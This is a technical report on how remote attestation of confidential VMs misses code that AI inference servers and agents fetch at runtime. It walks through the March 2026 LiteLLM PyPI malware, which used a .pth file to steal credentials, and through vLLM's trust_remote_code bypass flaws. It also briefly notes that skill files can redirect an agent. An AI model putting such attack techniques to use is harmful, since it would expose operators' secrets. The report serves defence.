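# Code fetched at runtime that escapes container image measurement in AI agent stacks

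## What a container image measurement records, and what it leaves out

Confidential computing lets a customer run software on somebody else's computer without trusting that computer's owner. In the cloud it usually takes the form of a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the machine that runs it. The processor can also sign a statement of what software the virtual machine started with, which a remote customer can check before sending any data. Producing and checking such statements is called attestation. Much of this software comes as a container image, an archive that holds a program together with the libraries and files it needs.

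AI software fits this arrangement badly because it often loads more code after it has started. This is true of inference servers, which run language models and answer requests, and of agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools. The extra code may be a package from a public index, a Python file that comes with a model, or a folder of instructions for a new task. None of it was in the image, so the signed statement is the same with or without it. In this report, "runtime-fetched code" means anything that determines what runs and that arrives or is created after the measured image has started.

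### Confidential VMs and attestation

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, which creates and schedules virtual machines (VMs), can read and change everything inside them. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are processor features that remove this access. A VM protected this way is called a confidential VM. The software inside it is the guest, and the machine and operator outside it are the host. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), AMD's design assumes a hostile host that can read and write the server's memory, rearrange the tables that map the guest's memory, pause and copy the guest, and control every device the guest talks to. Against such a host, the hardware keeps the guest's memory secret and lets the guest detect tampering. It cannot keep the guest running, because the host can always switch it off, and it does not protect data on the network or on disk,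 which the guest has to encrypt itself.

The IETF's *RFC 9334*, the standard architecture for attestation, divides the work among three parties. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result, for instance by releasing a decryption key. In practice the verifier and the relying party are often the same organisation. The evidence consists mainly of measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration, a short value that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different data. The verifier compares the hashes in the evidence with a list of the hashes it expects, called reference values.

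On AMD hardware, the chip signs the report with a key it derives from secrets fused in at manufacture, and a chain of certificates links that key to AMD. The guest can add 64 bytes of its own to each report. If those bytes are the hash of a fresh encryption key, the customer can tell that an encrypted connection using that key ends inside the guest described in the report, not at another machine that copied the report.

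### From the processor to a file in the image

A processor's signature covers a Python file in a container through a chain of hashes, in which each component contains or accompanies the hash of the next.

The chain begins while the host is loading the guest. On SEV-SNP, a small security processor on the chip reads the guest's initial memory one page at a time and updates a running value called the launch digest. Each new digest is a hash of the previous digest, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. The final digest therefore depends on every measured byte and on the loading order. According to Asad and colleagues, it typically covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, a small initial file system, the kernel's command line and the processor's starting state.

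The launch digest does not cover the disk by itself. Magnus Kulke, a Microsoft engineer who works on the Confidential Containers project, describes the usual remedy in *Building Trust into OS images for Confidential Containers* (2024). A Linux feature called dm-verity builds a tree of hashes over the blocks of a read-only disk and checks each block whenever the guest reads it. The root hash at the top of the tree covers the whole disk, so if the measured command line includes that hash, the launch digest covers the disk before the guest reads it. Kulke tests this by altering one letter in the raw disk image, changing "CoCo" to "DoCo" in a file, and any attempt to read the file then fails.

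Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast* documents the rest of the chain in a working product. The disk contains the guest agent, a program that starts containers at the host's request, but only those allowed by a policy file that the host delivers. A hash of the policy is stored in a field of the signed report that nobody can alter after launch (HOSTDATA on AMD, MRCONFIGID on Intel), and the agent checks the file against this hash before accepting it. If a dishonest host substitutes a laxer policy but keeps the old hash, the agent rejects the file. If the host also supplies a new hash to match, that hash will not be on the verifier's list.

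Finally, the policy identifies the container. The Open Container Initiative (OCI) image specification defines a digest as a collision-resistant hash of some content's bytes. An image includes layers, which are archives of files; a configuration, which includes the start command; and a manifest, which lists the hashes of the configuration and of every layer. The image digest is the hash of the manifest. Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI image specification* points out that the image digest therefore depends on the real contents of the layers. Changing one character in one file changes the hash of its layer, which changes the manifest and so the image digest. A tag such as "latest" is not tied to specific contents, because its owner can attach it to a different image at any time.

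### Registers that software can extend

Nothing in this chain can change after launch, and so nothing in it can reflect what happens afterwards. Some hardware also offers runtime registers, which software inside the guest can update while it runs, though only by one operation, called extending:

new = Hash(old || digest)

The sign || means that the two values stand end to end. Suppose a register starts at zero, and the guest loads a script with digest *a* and then a plugin with digest *b*:

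R1 = Hash(0 || a)
R2 = Hash(R1 || b)

Loading the plugin before the script would give a different value, Hash(Hash(0 || b) || a), because the input to the outer hash is different. In *Policing a Sandbox*, Kulke works through a first step in which extending a register of 32 zero bytes with the SHA-256 digest of a configuration file gives a value that begins 7aaf1929.

If the plugin is malicious, its author may want to erase the trace. The attacker can only extend the register again, so getting back to R1 would require a value *x* for which Hash(R2 || x) equals R1. Finding one is practically impossible with a sound hash function. The same one-way property prevents a verifier from recovering *a* and *b* from R2, so the verifier also needs a log of the entries. The log can come from an untrusted source, because the verifier repeats the calculation from zero and rejects any log that does not produce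 R2.

Processors differ in the runtime registers they provide. Intel TDX gives each guest four, RTMR0 to RTMR3, besides a read-only launch value called MRTD. The Linux kernel (2025) exposes them as files from version 6.16 on, and a program extends a register by writing 48 bytes to its file. Measurements of the later boot steps already use part of this space, according to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*. *tsm*, a proposal to the kernel's developers (Ortiz, 2024), lists Arm's and RISC-V's confidential-computing designs, but not AMD's, as having similar registers.

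A guest on SEV-SNP needs a vTPM instead, a software version of the TPM security chip, whose registers are called PCRs. The vTPM runs inside the confidential VM but at a higher privilege level than the guest's operating system, so ordinary guest software cannot tamper with it. Kulke explains that on Azure's confidential VMs, the kernel loads only after the guest has obtained its hardware report, so the measurements of the kernel and everything loaded later have to go into the vTPM.

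A runtime register changes only when a program extends it. If nothing in the guest measures a download, the machine's measurements will not reflect it, whether the machine has four runtime registers or none.

### Why the policy sits inside the guest

Confidential Containers, an open-source project, had to find a way to attest workloads that keep changing. Its basic unit is the pod, a group of containers that start and run together. Pods are run by Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. The controlling part of Kubernetes is untrusted. It creates, updates and deletes containers by sending commands to the guest agent, and it modifies what the user specified, for example by adding environment variables. Valdez and colleagues (2024) attacked this command interface when it was unprotected, and were able to leak a neighbouring container's memory and control the execution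 of containers.

Kulke (2025), in *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*, describes the designs the project considered. One was to restrict Kubernetes to a small set of predictable operations, but its interface is enormous and still growing, and nobody can easily foresee every change that might make a harmless specification harmful. Another was to record each command in a runtime register, much as the Linux feature IMA does for files, and let the verifier replay the log. However, some hardware lacks these registers, and Kubernetes supplies environment variables and other details that make the expected value hard to compute in advance.

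The project chose a policy that the guest agent enforces on every command. Such a policy can require specific properties, such as a particular image digest, while allowing harmless variation and refusing everything else. Another reason, according to Kulke, is that developers can maintain the policy engine alongside the agent's own interface, and users don't need to master the details of either. In Kulke's example, the policy permits an nginx web server with one exact digest and a few commands. An administrator can run "whoami" in the container but not "ls", which lists files.

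The project puts the policy's hash in the hardware report, through either the launch field or a runtime register. An ordinary record in guest memory would have been simplest, but a malicious container that broke out of its confinement could rewrite it.

Having a policy does not by itself provide much assurance. Red Hat warns in *Chapter 3. Configure* of its confidential containers guide that the default policy is permissive and unfit for production. Edgeless Systems concedes that in its product Contrast, the host can start containers in any order or omit some, and that volumes other than the container's root volume have no integrity checks. Kulke doubts that policy alone is enough and lists serving language models among the long-running jobs for which one might want continuous measurement.

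A form of logging has since returned as an option. *Runtime Attestation*, a page of the project's documentation last revised in February 2026, describes an interface through which a workload can submit arbitrary data to an event log. On TDX, the entries usually end up in RTMR3. An operator must enable the feature and the workload must submit the data, so if a program downloads a plugin without reporting it, the log does not change.

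### Parma and its proof

*Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) makes the most developed case for an in-guest policy. It describes the Microsoft design behind Confidential Containers on Azure Container Instances, and begins with an attack that a launch measurement cannot prevent. The host starts exactly the containers the customer expects, waits until a verifier has checked the report and released the customer's key, and then adds a malicious container to the group. An updated report would not help, because the verifier has already released the key.

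Parma uses an attested execution policy, which the customer writes before launch. The policy governs 17 actions that the host can request of the guest agent. When the host requests a layer mount, the agent compares the layer's dm-verity root hash with the hashes in the policy. For a request to combine layers into one file system, the agent checks their order. For a request to start a container, it checks the command, environment variables, working directory and mounts. The signed report includes a hash of the policy.

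The security argument is by induction. The starting state is fully measured, and every later step is a listed action that must pass a check whose content the customer fixed before launch. If the checks ensure that each step preserves integrity and confidentiality, any sequence of steps preserves them too. On a standard set of processor benchmarks, running in a confidential VM had an average overhead of 13%, and the policy added less than 1%. For NVIDIA's Triton inference server, the figures were 26% and 1%.

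Johnson and colleagues call this an inductive proof over all future states of the container group, but it covers only states that the host can bring about through requests to the guest agent. A program in an approved container can open a network connection, download a file and run it without making any such request, and none of the 17 actions corresponds to what it does. If the program saves the file, it is normally stored in the container's writable scratch space. Parma encrypts that space and protects it against the host, but the policy contains no hash of its contents and could hardly include one, since the contents do not exist when the customer writes the policy.

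### The gap, and the pinned fetch

The gap, then, is this: the image digest covers the program that fetches, and does not cover what it fetches.

Suppose an image's start script installs the newest release of a package and then launches an inference server. If an operator starts the image on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the package's publisher uploads a new release in between, the two machines run different code. The launch digest, policy hash and image digest are the same on both days, and so are the runtime registers, unless something in the guest measured the package. The verifier accepts both machines. Asad and colleagues list code downloaded over the network among what a launch measurement omits. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025), in *Full Trust Alchemist*, regard software that starts after boot as a blind spot that an attacker could use to mislead verifiers.

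The measurement accurately identifies a script that installs whatever is newest, so a careful verifier could read the script and refuse to list its hash. This is a good reason to inspect images for fetches before approving them. But the verifier would have to find every fetch, including those that happen deep inside a library because of a default setting. The measurement also can't distinguish a machine that ran the script on Monday from one that ran it on Tuesday, even if they installed different versions.

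A pinned fetch does not open the gap, because the measured image contains the expected hash of the download, and measured code checks the download against that hash before using it. Different bytes would fail the check, and a different expected hash would change the image digest. The launch evidence therefore covers the download as firmly as if it had been in the image. The same principle applies to a dm-verity disk and, provided that the policy names it by digest, to the container image in Confidential Containers. According to Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum (2024), in *Confidential Containers Self-assessment*, the guest pulls and unpacks its images after boot so that the host does not see their contents.

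A hash check extends the image measurement to code fetched at runtime only if several conditions hold. The expected hash must be in something measured, not in a file that arrives with the code. It must cover every byte that determines what runs, including dependencies. The check must happen before the code is first used, and a mismatch must stop the program, not just log a warning. The bytes that run must be the same bytes that passed the check, which isn't guaranteed if another process can rewrite the file in between; dm-verity avoids this problem by checking at every read. Finally, the fetched code must not fetch anything else without a pinned hash.

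This last condition is easy to miss, even when setting up a verifier. NVIDIA's documentation page *Attestation* explains how to set up a test copy of Trustee, the verifier software of Confidential Containers, from its release 0.21.0. The release number fixes a configuration file, but that file refers to three container images by the tag "latest", so a user who follows the release still gets whatever images are current that day. NVIDIA points this out and supplies exact digests to use instead.

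Pinning also means that each new version of the download requires a new image, a new image digest and a new reference value at every verifier. Developers often fetch code at startup to avoid rebuilding the image.

### Known, harmless, confined

Even a perfect measurement can settle only one of three questions that people tend to conflate. It can show whether code is known, meaning that the verifier can tell which bytes ran.

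A measurement "is identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it, so it does not show whether the code is harmless. The report on an image with a backdoor will be correct, but it will protect nobody unless someone has examined the image and removed its hash from the list of accepted hashes. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum also state that Confidential Containers does not protect data from an adversary inside the confidential VM, who may have got in through an unpatched flaw in a container.

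Whether code is known is a separate question from whether it is confined, meaning how much it could reach if it turned out to be bad. A pinned package with a backdoor, for example, is known but still harmful. Xu Wang, a co-founder of Kata Containers, the software that puts each pod in its own virtual machine, told Superuser, an OpenInfra Foundation publication, that an agent may run code written by a model. Nobody can guarantee that such code is safe, so Wang's approach is to enclose it in a stronger sandbox. The sandbox limits the damage, but a verifier still can't learn from it what ran inside. A confidential VM keeps the host out but does not by itself confine the code inside, which may be free to read the customer's data and send it anywhere the network allows.

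Five kinds of runtime-fetched code are common in AI software. Start scripts and tools can install packages from public indexes at startup, as in the LiteLLM incident of March 2026. Model repositories can contain Python files beside the model's weights, and an inference server may import those files when it loads the model. MCP servers, which offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, may come from a command that downloads the current version each time it runs. Skill files are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task, and the instructions can redirect the agent even without a script. GPU kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor, may be downloaded or compiled on first use, and the machine code of those compiled on first use was never in any image.

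## Packages installed at startup: the LiteLLM releases of March 2026

Many container images don't include all the packages they need, so the start script runs pip, Python's package installer, before launching the server or agent. Developers do this partly to keep images small, since AI libraries can take up gigabytes and not every user needs all of them. It also lets one image serve many users, with a setting supplied at startup that determines which plugins to install. And a new model may need a package that the image lacks, which developers can add with one line in the script instead of rebuilding the image.

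That line often names a package without an exact version, such as "litellm" or "litellm>=1.0". pip gets a list of releases from PyPI, the public Python Package Index, discards those that do not fit the version range, the Python version or the processor, and normally takes the highest version left. It does the same for each package that this release depends on, and tries other versions if two requirements conflict. By default pip ignores the age of a release, so it can choose one uploaded a minute ago over one that people have used for a month. If the image already contains a suitable version, pip keeps it unless the script specifies an upgrade.

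### A stolen token and two releases

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single interface to many providers' models. Companies also run it as a central gateway, so one machine may hold API keys for several providers, as the security company Snyk points out in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026).

The attack on LiteLLM began with another unpinned download. LiteLLM's build pipeline checked its code with Trivy, an open-source security scanner. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the pipeline installed the newest Trivy on every run, without pinning a version or verifying a checksum. On 19 March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy. When LiteLLM's pipeline ran that version, it could read the environment variables, which included the company's long-lived token for publishing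 to PyPI. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), blames the unpinned scanner, the exposed credentials and the single environment shared by every step of the pipeline.

With the token, the attackers could upload releases to PyPI without touching LiteLLM's source code. They published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Its payload was in proxy_server.py, so it ran only when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52 with the same payload and a new file, litellm_init.pth, which let the payload run without that import.

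Python reads the .pth files in its package folder every time it starts. Most lines in these files name a folder where Python should look for modules, but Python executes any line that begins with "import", even if the program never uses the package that supplied the file. Some legitimate tools rely on this, including Coverage.py, which records which parts of a program run and uses a .pth file to start recording early, as its developer explains in a discussion of *PEP 829*. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?*, that proposal, which Python's developers accepted in April 2026 for version 3.15, moves startup code into separate .start files. The change makes startup code easier to find but does not stop the attack, because code named in a .start file also runs at every start, and Python still executes the old import lines during the transition.

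The payload collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, environment variables and database passwords, encrypted them, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, a domain registered the day before. It also tried to install a backdoor that checked another address every five minutes for a program to download and run. Through this backdoor, the attackers could change what an infected machine ran without uploading anything else to PyPI.

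### Discovery and removal

The malware was exposed by a bug that made its .pth file start a second Python process, which read the same file and started a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, ran into this while testing an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recounts that the plugin had pulled in LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. McMahon opened a public issue at 11:48. About an hour later, by Snyk's count, the attackers flooded it with 88 comments from 73 accounts in 102 seconds, then closed it from a LiteLLM maintainer's account.

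Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined the package, and Snyk gives about three hours. PyPI, which imposed the quarantine, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine in its *Incident Report* (2026). Counted from the first upload, the quarantine began at about 13:11 UTC. PyPI's figure also fits the other events better, because a 40-minute window would have closed at about 11:19, half an hour before McMahon's public issue. Despite its shorter estimate, LiteLLM warned everyone who had installed or upgraded the package up to 16:00.

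The download count depends on how long the window is taken to be. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports an early FutureSearch count of 46,996 downloads in what was thought to be a 46-minute window, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full period. PyPI also calculated from LiteLLM's usual traffic that 40–50% of all installs were unpinned and fetched the latest version each time. That figure includes developers' laptops and build jobs as well as servers starting up. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains (Markovic, 2026, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*).

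### Why pip accepted the file

pip does check hashes. Python packages usually come as wheels, which are zip archives, and PyPI lists a hash for each wheel, which pip compares with the download. The wheel also contains a file called RECORD, which lists the hashes of the individual files inside. Snyk found that RECORD correctly listed litellm_init.pth, so there was no mismatch anywhere.

The attackers wrote RECORD, and PyPI's hash is computed from the archive they uploaded, so both match the malicious wheel. A match shows that the wheel was not altered between PyPI and the machine, and in this attack it was not. To catch a malicious release, pip would need a hash from another source, recorded before the attack.

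With the option "--require-hashes", pip compares each download with the hashes in the user's requirements file. A file from 23 March could not have contained the hash of a release made on the 24th, so pip would not have accepted the malicious wheel. Snyk claims that pip would have accepted it even with this option, but that is right only for a user whose file already listed that wheel's hash.

### Two pods with the same digest

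Suppose an image does not include LiteLLM, and its start script runs "pip install litellm" before launching a Python agent. Kubernetes starts one pod from this image at 10:00 UTC on 24 March and another at 11:00, both in confidential VMs with the same configuration. The letters stand for hash values.

| | Pod started at 10:00 | Pod started at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch digest | L | L |
| Policy hash | P | P |
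| Image digest | D | D |
| Runtime registers, if nothing measures the install | R | R |
| LiteLLM version installed | 1.82.6 | 1.82.8 |
| What runs when the script launches Python | the agent | the credential stealer, then the agent |

At 10:00 the newest release is 1.82.6, the last clean one. At 11:00 it is 1.82.8, released eight minutes earlier. In the second pod, Python reads the .pth file before it runs the agent's first line. A bug in the malware may then use up the pod's memory and stop the agent soon after it starts.

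The verifier receives the same measurements from both pods and accepts both. If it then releases a decryption key to each, the second pod's key goes to a guest where malware is collecting environment variables and files. Neither memory encryption nor the execution policy restrains a program inside the guest, so the malware can send this data out in an ordinary web request unless something blocks outbound traffic.

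The version a pod installed depended on when it started. A pod started at 10:45 would have installed 1.82.7, whose malicious code would have run only if the agent imported the proxy module. By 16:00 the bad releases were gone from PyPI, and a new pod would have installed 1.82.6 again. The pod started at 10:00 was safe, but if Kubernetes had replaced it at 11:00, the replacement would have installed 1.82.8. No one could have told these pods apart afterwards from the attestation evidence alone.

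### Fixing the version

The simplest remedy is to install packages while building the image and remove pip from the start script. The image digest then covers the packages, and every pod runs the same version of LiteLLM. The LiteLLM team reports that the March attack did not affect users of its official Docker image, and attributes this to the image's pinned dependencies.

Moving the install to the image build is not enough if the version stays unpinned. LiteLLM's list of possibly affected users also includes anyone who built an image with an unpinned "pip install litellm" during the attack. Every pod started from such an image would contain the malware, no matter when the pod started. But the image would have a new digest, and a verifier that still expected the previous day's digest would reject it.

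A team that wants to keep installing packages at startup can put a lock file in the measured image. A lock file lists an exact version and hash for every package, including indirect dependencies, and with "--require-hashes" pip refuses anything not on the list. This makes the install a pinned fetch, so the two pods would install the same bytes or fail to start. Many developers use the output of "pip freeze" for this purpose, but PyPI warns that it is not a lock file because it records versions without hashes. To build a package distributed as source code, pip may also download build tools that the listed hashes do not cover, so a strict setup accepts only wheels.

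The lock's protection also depends on when it was made. A developer who refreshed it at 11:00 on 24 March would have recorded the hash of the malicious wheel, and pip would have accepted that wheel from then on. There is no sign that this happened widely. Sourcegraph's *detecting supply chain attacks at scale with deep search* reports that a search of the company's indexed code repositories found no project pinned to either bad version.

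Libraries are harder to protect than applications because their published requirements are usually ranges. FutureSearch analyzed the 2,337 packages that depended directly on LiteLLM in *Have you been pwned?* and found that 88% had requirements that would have allowed a malicious version. A library's developers may use a lock file for their own builds, but pip ignores it when somebody else installs the library, so an image needs its own complete lock file.

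A private mirror, an internal server with copies of packages, lets a company control which releases its machines can install. A mirror that requires staff to approve each release would probably have kept the March releases out, but one that copies PyPI on demand would have served 1.82.8 at 11:00, as PyPI did. Either way, the attestation evidence stays the same when the mirror's contents change, so the verifier has to trust whoever runs the mirror. If the cloud operator runs it, the customer is trusting the party that confidential computing was meant to exclude.

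PyPI recommends a related measure, the cooldown, in which the installer ignores releases younger than, say, three days. This would have protected the second pod. The installed version would still depend on the installation date, however, because the newest release that is at least three days old also changes from week to week. Cooldowns also delay security fixes. LiteLLM (2026), announcing a private registry for urgent fixes, warns that with AI agents a public patch can give attackers "an immediate blueprint" before users have upgraded. PyPI advises pairing cooldowns with vulnerability scanning so that security fixes can skip the wait.

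### Malicious code inside the measured image

Installing packages at build time does not protect users if the build fetches the wrong package. The Dockerfile for vLLM, a widely used inference server, had this weakness (CVE-2026-54232).

The Dockerfile installed flashinfer-jit-cache, a package of ready-made GPU kernels. Its developers hosted it on their own index, not on PyPI, where nobody had registered the name. The Dockerfile added the developers' index with "--extra-index-url", which keeps PyPI as a source. It also set the installer, a pip alternative called uv, to use the "unsafe-best-match" strategy. vuln.today's *vLLM CVE-2026-54232* (2026) explains that uv then compares the versions on all indexes and takes the highest.

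An attacker therefore needed only to register the free name on PyPI and upload a suitable version, an attack known as dependency confusion. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54232* (2026), version 0.6.11.post2 would have let the attacker run code as root during the build and put a backdoor in every resulting image, with access to users' prompts, API credentials and model data. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.22.1, and vuln.today listed no known public exploit when the record appeared in June 2026. The site describes users of ready-made vLLM images as not directly exposed, but that assumes that whoever built those images did not fetch a malicious package.

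If someone had exploited the flaw, a team that took its reference value from its own build would have added the backdoored image's digest to the list of accepted digests. Building the package into the image would have included it in the measurement but not made it harmless. Specifying the genuine wheel's hash in the Dockerfile would have stopped the attack, so a build needs the same lock file as a startup install.

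In October 2026, an attacker who had gained control of LiteLLM's code repositories used the company's official pipeline to build, sign and publish a malicious version 1.107.0, according to Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. This time the official Docker images were affected too. Markovic reports that the tag "latest" and three others pointed to the malicious build for about two and a half hours. The malware again used a .pth file, and the public source code for that version did not contain it, as GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026) records. LiteLLM had begun signing its images after the March attack, but the signatures could not help because the attacker controlled the pipeline that produced them.

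Measurement still made the cleanup easier for anyone who ran the October image in a confidential VM. The bad image has its own digest, so an operator can find every pod that reported it, and a verifier can refuse it from then on. A startup install in March left no such digest to look for. LiteLLM told users to search their package folders for litellm_init.pth and check their deployment logs. In a confidential VM, users have to run the folder search inside the guest, with software that the malware may already have altered.

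## Python code in model repositories: three flaws in vLLM

An operator who installs every package at build time can still download unmeasured Python code along with the model. Model weights can be hundreds of gigabytes, so operators often leave them out of the image and have the inference server download them at startup. A common source is the Hugging Face Hub, which hosts models for anyone to download. Each model there has a git repository, and its owner can add any file to it, including Python code.

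### How a repository supplies code

Besides the weights, a server needs code that defines the model's layers and calculations. Hugging Face's Transformers library includes this code for hundreds of model types, but not for brand-new designs. Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* shows developers how to publish the missing code with the model so that others can use it with Transformers.

The repository's settings file, config.json, points to this code through an entry named auto_map. Clay-Atlas (2024), a programming blog, gives an example for a modified Mistral model, with lines such as this:

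"AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_bimistral.MistralBiForCausalLM"

The left side is the generic class that a program requests from Transformers to load a text generator. The right side names a file, modeling_bimistral.py, and a class inside it. If an entry starts with the name of another repository and two hyphens, as in "someone/other--modeling_x.ModelX", the file comes from that repository.

The Transformers function get_class_from_dynamic_module downloads the file named in the entry to a cache folder, imports it and returns the class. Python executes a file's top-level statements during import, so malicious code can run before anything uses the class. The code runs inside the server's process, where it can read later prompts.

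A setting called trust_remote_code is supposed to prevent this. It is off by default, and Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* advises users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. vLLM has a launch flag of the same name. However, get_class_from_dynamic_module does not check the setting itself. The calling code must do that, and some code in vLLM called the function without checking.

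### Three ways past the setting

vLLM loads a model in stages. vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face* describes the first, in which the server downloads config.json and uses its model_type field to choose a configuration class. The server then looks up the model's architecture in its own registry to find the class that runs the model. Finally, that class may load components of its own, such as the part that processes images. Each stage had a flaw.

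CVE-2025-66448 was in the first stage. vLLM had a special configuration class for Nemotron Nano VL, an NVIDIA model type that handles images and text. If the image part of the configuration contained an `auto_map` entry, the class split the entry at the two hyphens, passed both halves to `get_class_from_dynamic_module`, and immediately created an object from the result, even when the caller had set `trust_remote_code` to false. OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config* (2026) describes an attack in which the victim loads a harmless-looking repository while a second one holds the malicious code. Searching the first repository for Python files would have found nothing. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.11.1. OSV gives no starting version and counts every earlier release as affected.

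The second flaw, CVE-2026-22807, was not limited to one model type. While looking for a class to run the model, vLLM's registry code loaded every auto_map entry without checking the setting. According to OSV's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* (2026), the malicious code ran during startup, before the server handled any request, so an attacker needed only control of the model's files, on the Hub or in a local folder, and no access to the server's interface. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.14.0.

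The fix added the missing check to the function that the registry uses to load such classes. In vLLM's current source code, this function first compares the setting with what the model needs. If the operator has not allowed remote code, the check raises an error, which the function catches. The function then logs a warning and returns no class, without downloading the file.

CVE-2026-27893 remained after both repairs because it was in the files for individual models. The Nemotron VL file hardcoded trust_remote_code=True when loading the image component, and the Kimi K2.5 file did the same when loading the image processor. Transformers checked the setting, but vLLM passed it this constant instead of the operator's choice. OSV's *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files Enables RCE* (2026) recommends replacing the constant with the operator's setting and raising a clear error if the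 component needs remote code. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 until vLLM fixed it in 0.18.0. The two model families are a narrower target than the registry was, but an attacker can declare either one in a malicious repository's config.json.

An operator who left the flag off and upgraded to each repaired version in turn would have had the following exposure:

| vLLM version in the image | Configuration loading | Registry lookup | Constant in model files |
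|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11.0 | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| 0.11.1 | fixed | exposed | exposed |
| 0.14.0 | fixed | fixed | exposed |
| 0.18.0 | fixed | fixed | fixed |

### One flaw with two numbers

CVE-2026-4944 is almost certainly a second number for the third vLLM flaw, although each publicly known flaw is supposed to have only one CVE number. GCVE's *Hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in vllm-project/vllm Bypasses User Security Control* (2026) names the same two files and constant, and also describes the problem as left over from the two earlier fixes.

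The dates suggest that GitHub and huntr, a site that pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI software, assigned the two numbers separately. Vulners' *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) links that number to a huntr report of 20 February. GitHub reserved CVE-2026-27893 four days later and published it on 26 March at 23:56 UTC, according to MITRE's official record (2026). huntr had reserved CVE-2026-4944 less than five minutes before GitHub's publication, and published it in May. Nobody seems to have linked the two records. OSV's entry for CVE-2026-27893 lists two other identifiers for the flaw but not CVE-2026-4944.

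The duplicate causes practical problems. GCVE's record for the huntr number lists every version up to "latest" as affected and lists no fixed release, so a scanner that relies on it may keep flagging a server that already runs 0.18.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* also uses the huntr number in its warning about two Red Hat AI products, and an operator who searches only for the GitHub number could miss the warning.

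### A measured flag that did not work

In a confidential container, the attestation covers the start command, including the trust_remote_code flag. A verifier can therefore require a command that leaves remote code disabled.

Suppose a confidential VM runs vLLM 0.13.0 with a command that disables remote code, and loads a model from the Hub's default branch. At first the repository holds only weights and settings. Then its owner, or someone who stole the owner's token, adds a Python file and an auto_map entry. The next time the server starts, it imports the file through the registry flaw. Its attestation evidence, which includes the command, is the same as before. A verifier can confirm from this evidence that the operator disabled remote code, but can't rule out that some ran.

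As with the October LiteLLM image, a verifier can refuse the affected images only once a flaw is public. vLLM versions 0.14.0 to 0.17.1 contained both earlier fixes but still had the third flaw.

vLLM was not the only project to make this kind of mistake. In July 2026 the security firm Zafran published several ways around the same setting in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators. As Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports, they shared one cause, which was that the library checked the setting at one point and loaded the code at another. In one case, if the user had not named a custom pipeline, the loader turned the empty value into a file name, None.py, and ran that file if the repository contained it. The check never looked for None.py.

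Hugging Face's fix, in diffusers 0.38.0, moved the check to the step that loads the code. This is more reliable than adding a check to each caller, because it also covers new callers. However, it would not have prevented the third vLLM flaw, because a check whose input is always "true" will pass wherever it is placed.

### Branches, commits and the server

Another diffusers flaw shows why it matters which version of a repository a server requests. The library fetched a model in two web requests, checking the configuration after the first and loading the code after the second. If the owner changed the repository in between, the library checked the old configuration but loaded code using the new one. Zafran measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds. The attack works only on a first download, when nothing is in the cache, but the owner of a popular repository could briefly publish a malicious configuration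 and compromise some of the many users downloading at that moment.

Hugging Face's loading functions have a "revision" argument that selects the version by branch, tag or commit, and the default is the branch "main". The owner moves a branch with every update, like the tag "latest" on a container image. In *LLM-jp-4のtrust_remote_codeを固定して監査する*, the Japanese developer hironakamura_ai advises users of the LLM-jp-4 33B model to fix the version before downloading the weights, because with "main" the same start command can load something different a week later.

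A commit hash identifies one fixed state of the whole repository. Git hashes every file, then the list of file names and their hashes, and then that result together with the date, author and previous commit. For very large files, git keeps a small pointer file containing the SHA-256 hash of the real content. Changing one character of a Python file therefore changes the commit hash, just as it would change an image digest. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends pinning a commit when loading custom code, so that later changes have no effect. If both of diffusers' requests had specified the same commit, the owner could not have switched the configuration between them.

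If an auto_map entry names a second repository, this pin fixes the text of the entry but not the file it points to. vLLM's configuration loader therefore accepts a separate argument, code_revision. Without it, the loader uses whatever is on the second repository's default branch. In the first vLLM flaw, the faulty line passed neither the pin nor code_revision, so an operator who had pinned the model would still have run the newest version of the attacker's code.

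When a fetch is pinned to a commit hash in the start command, the hash is measured, but the client must also check the download against it. Hugging Face does not guarantee this check in its guide. At least through its 2025 releases, the company's download library compared a finished file's size with the size the server had reported, but did not recompute the hashes that lead up to the commit. Recomputing them requires the commit itself and git's lists of files, as well as the downloaded file. In effect, the client relies on the server to send the right files for the commit it requests.

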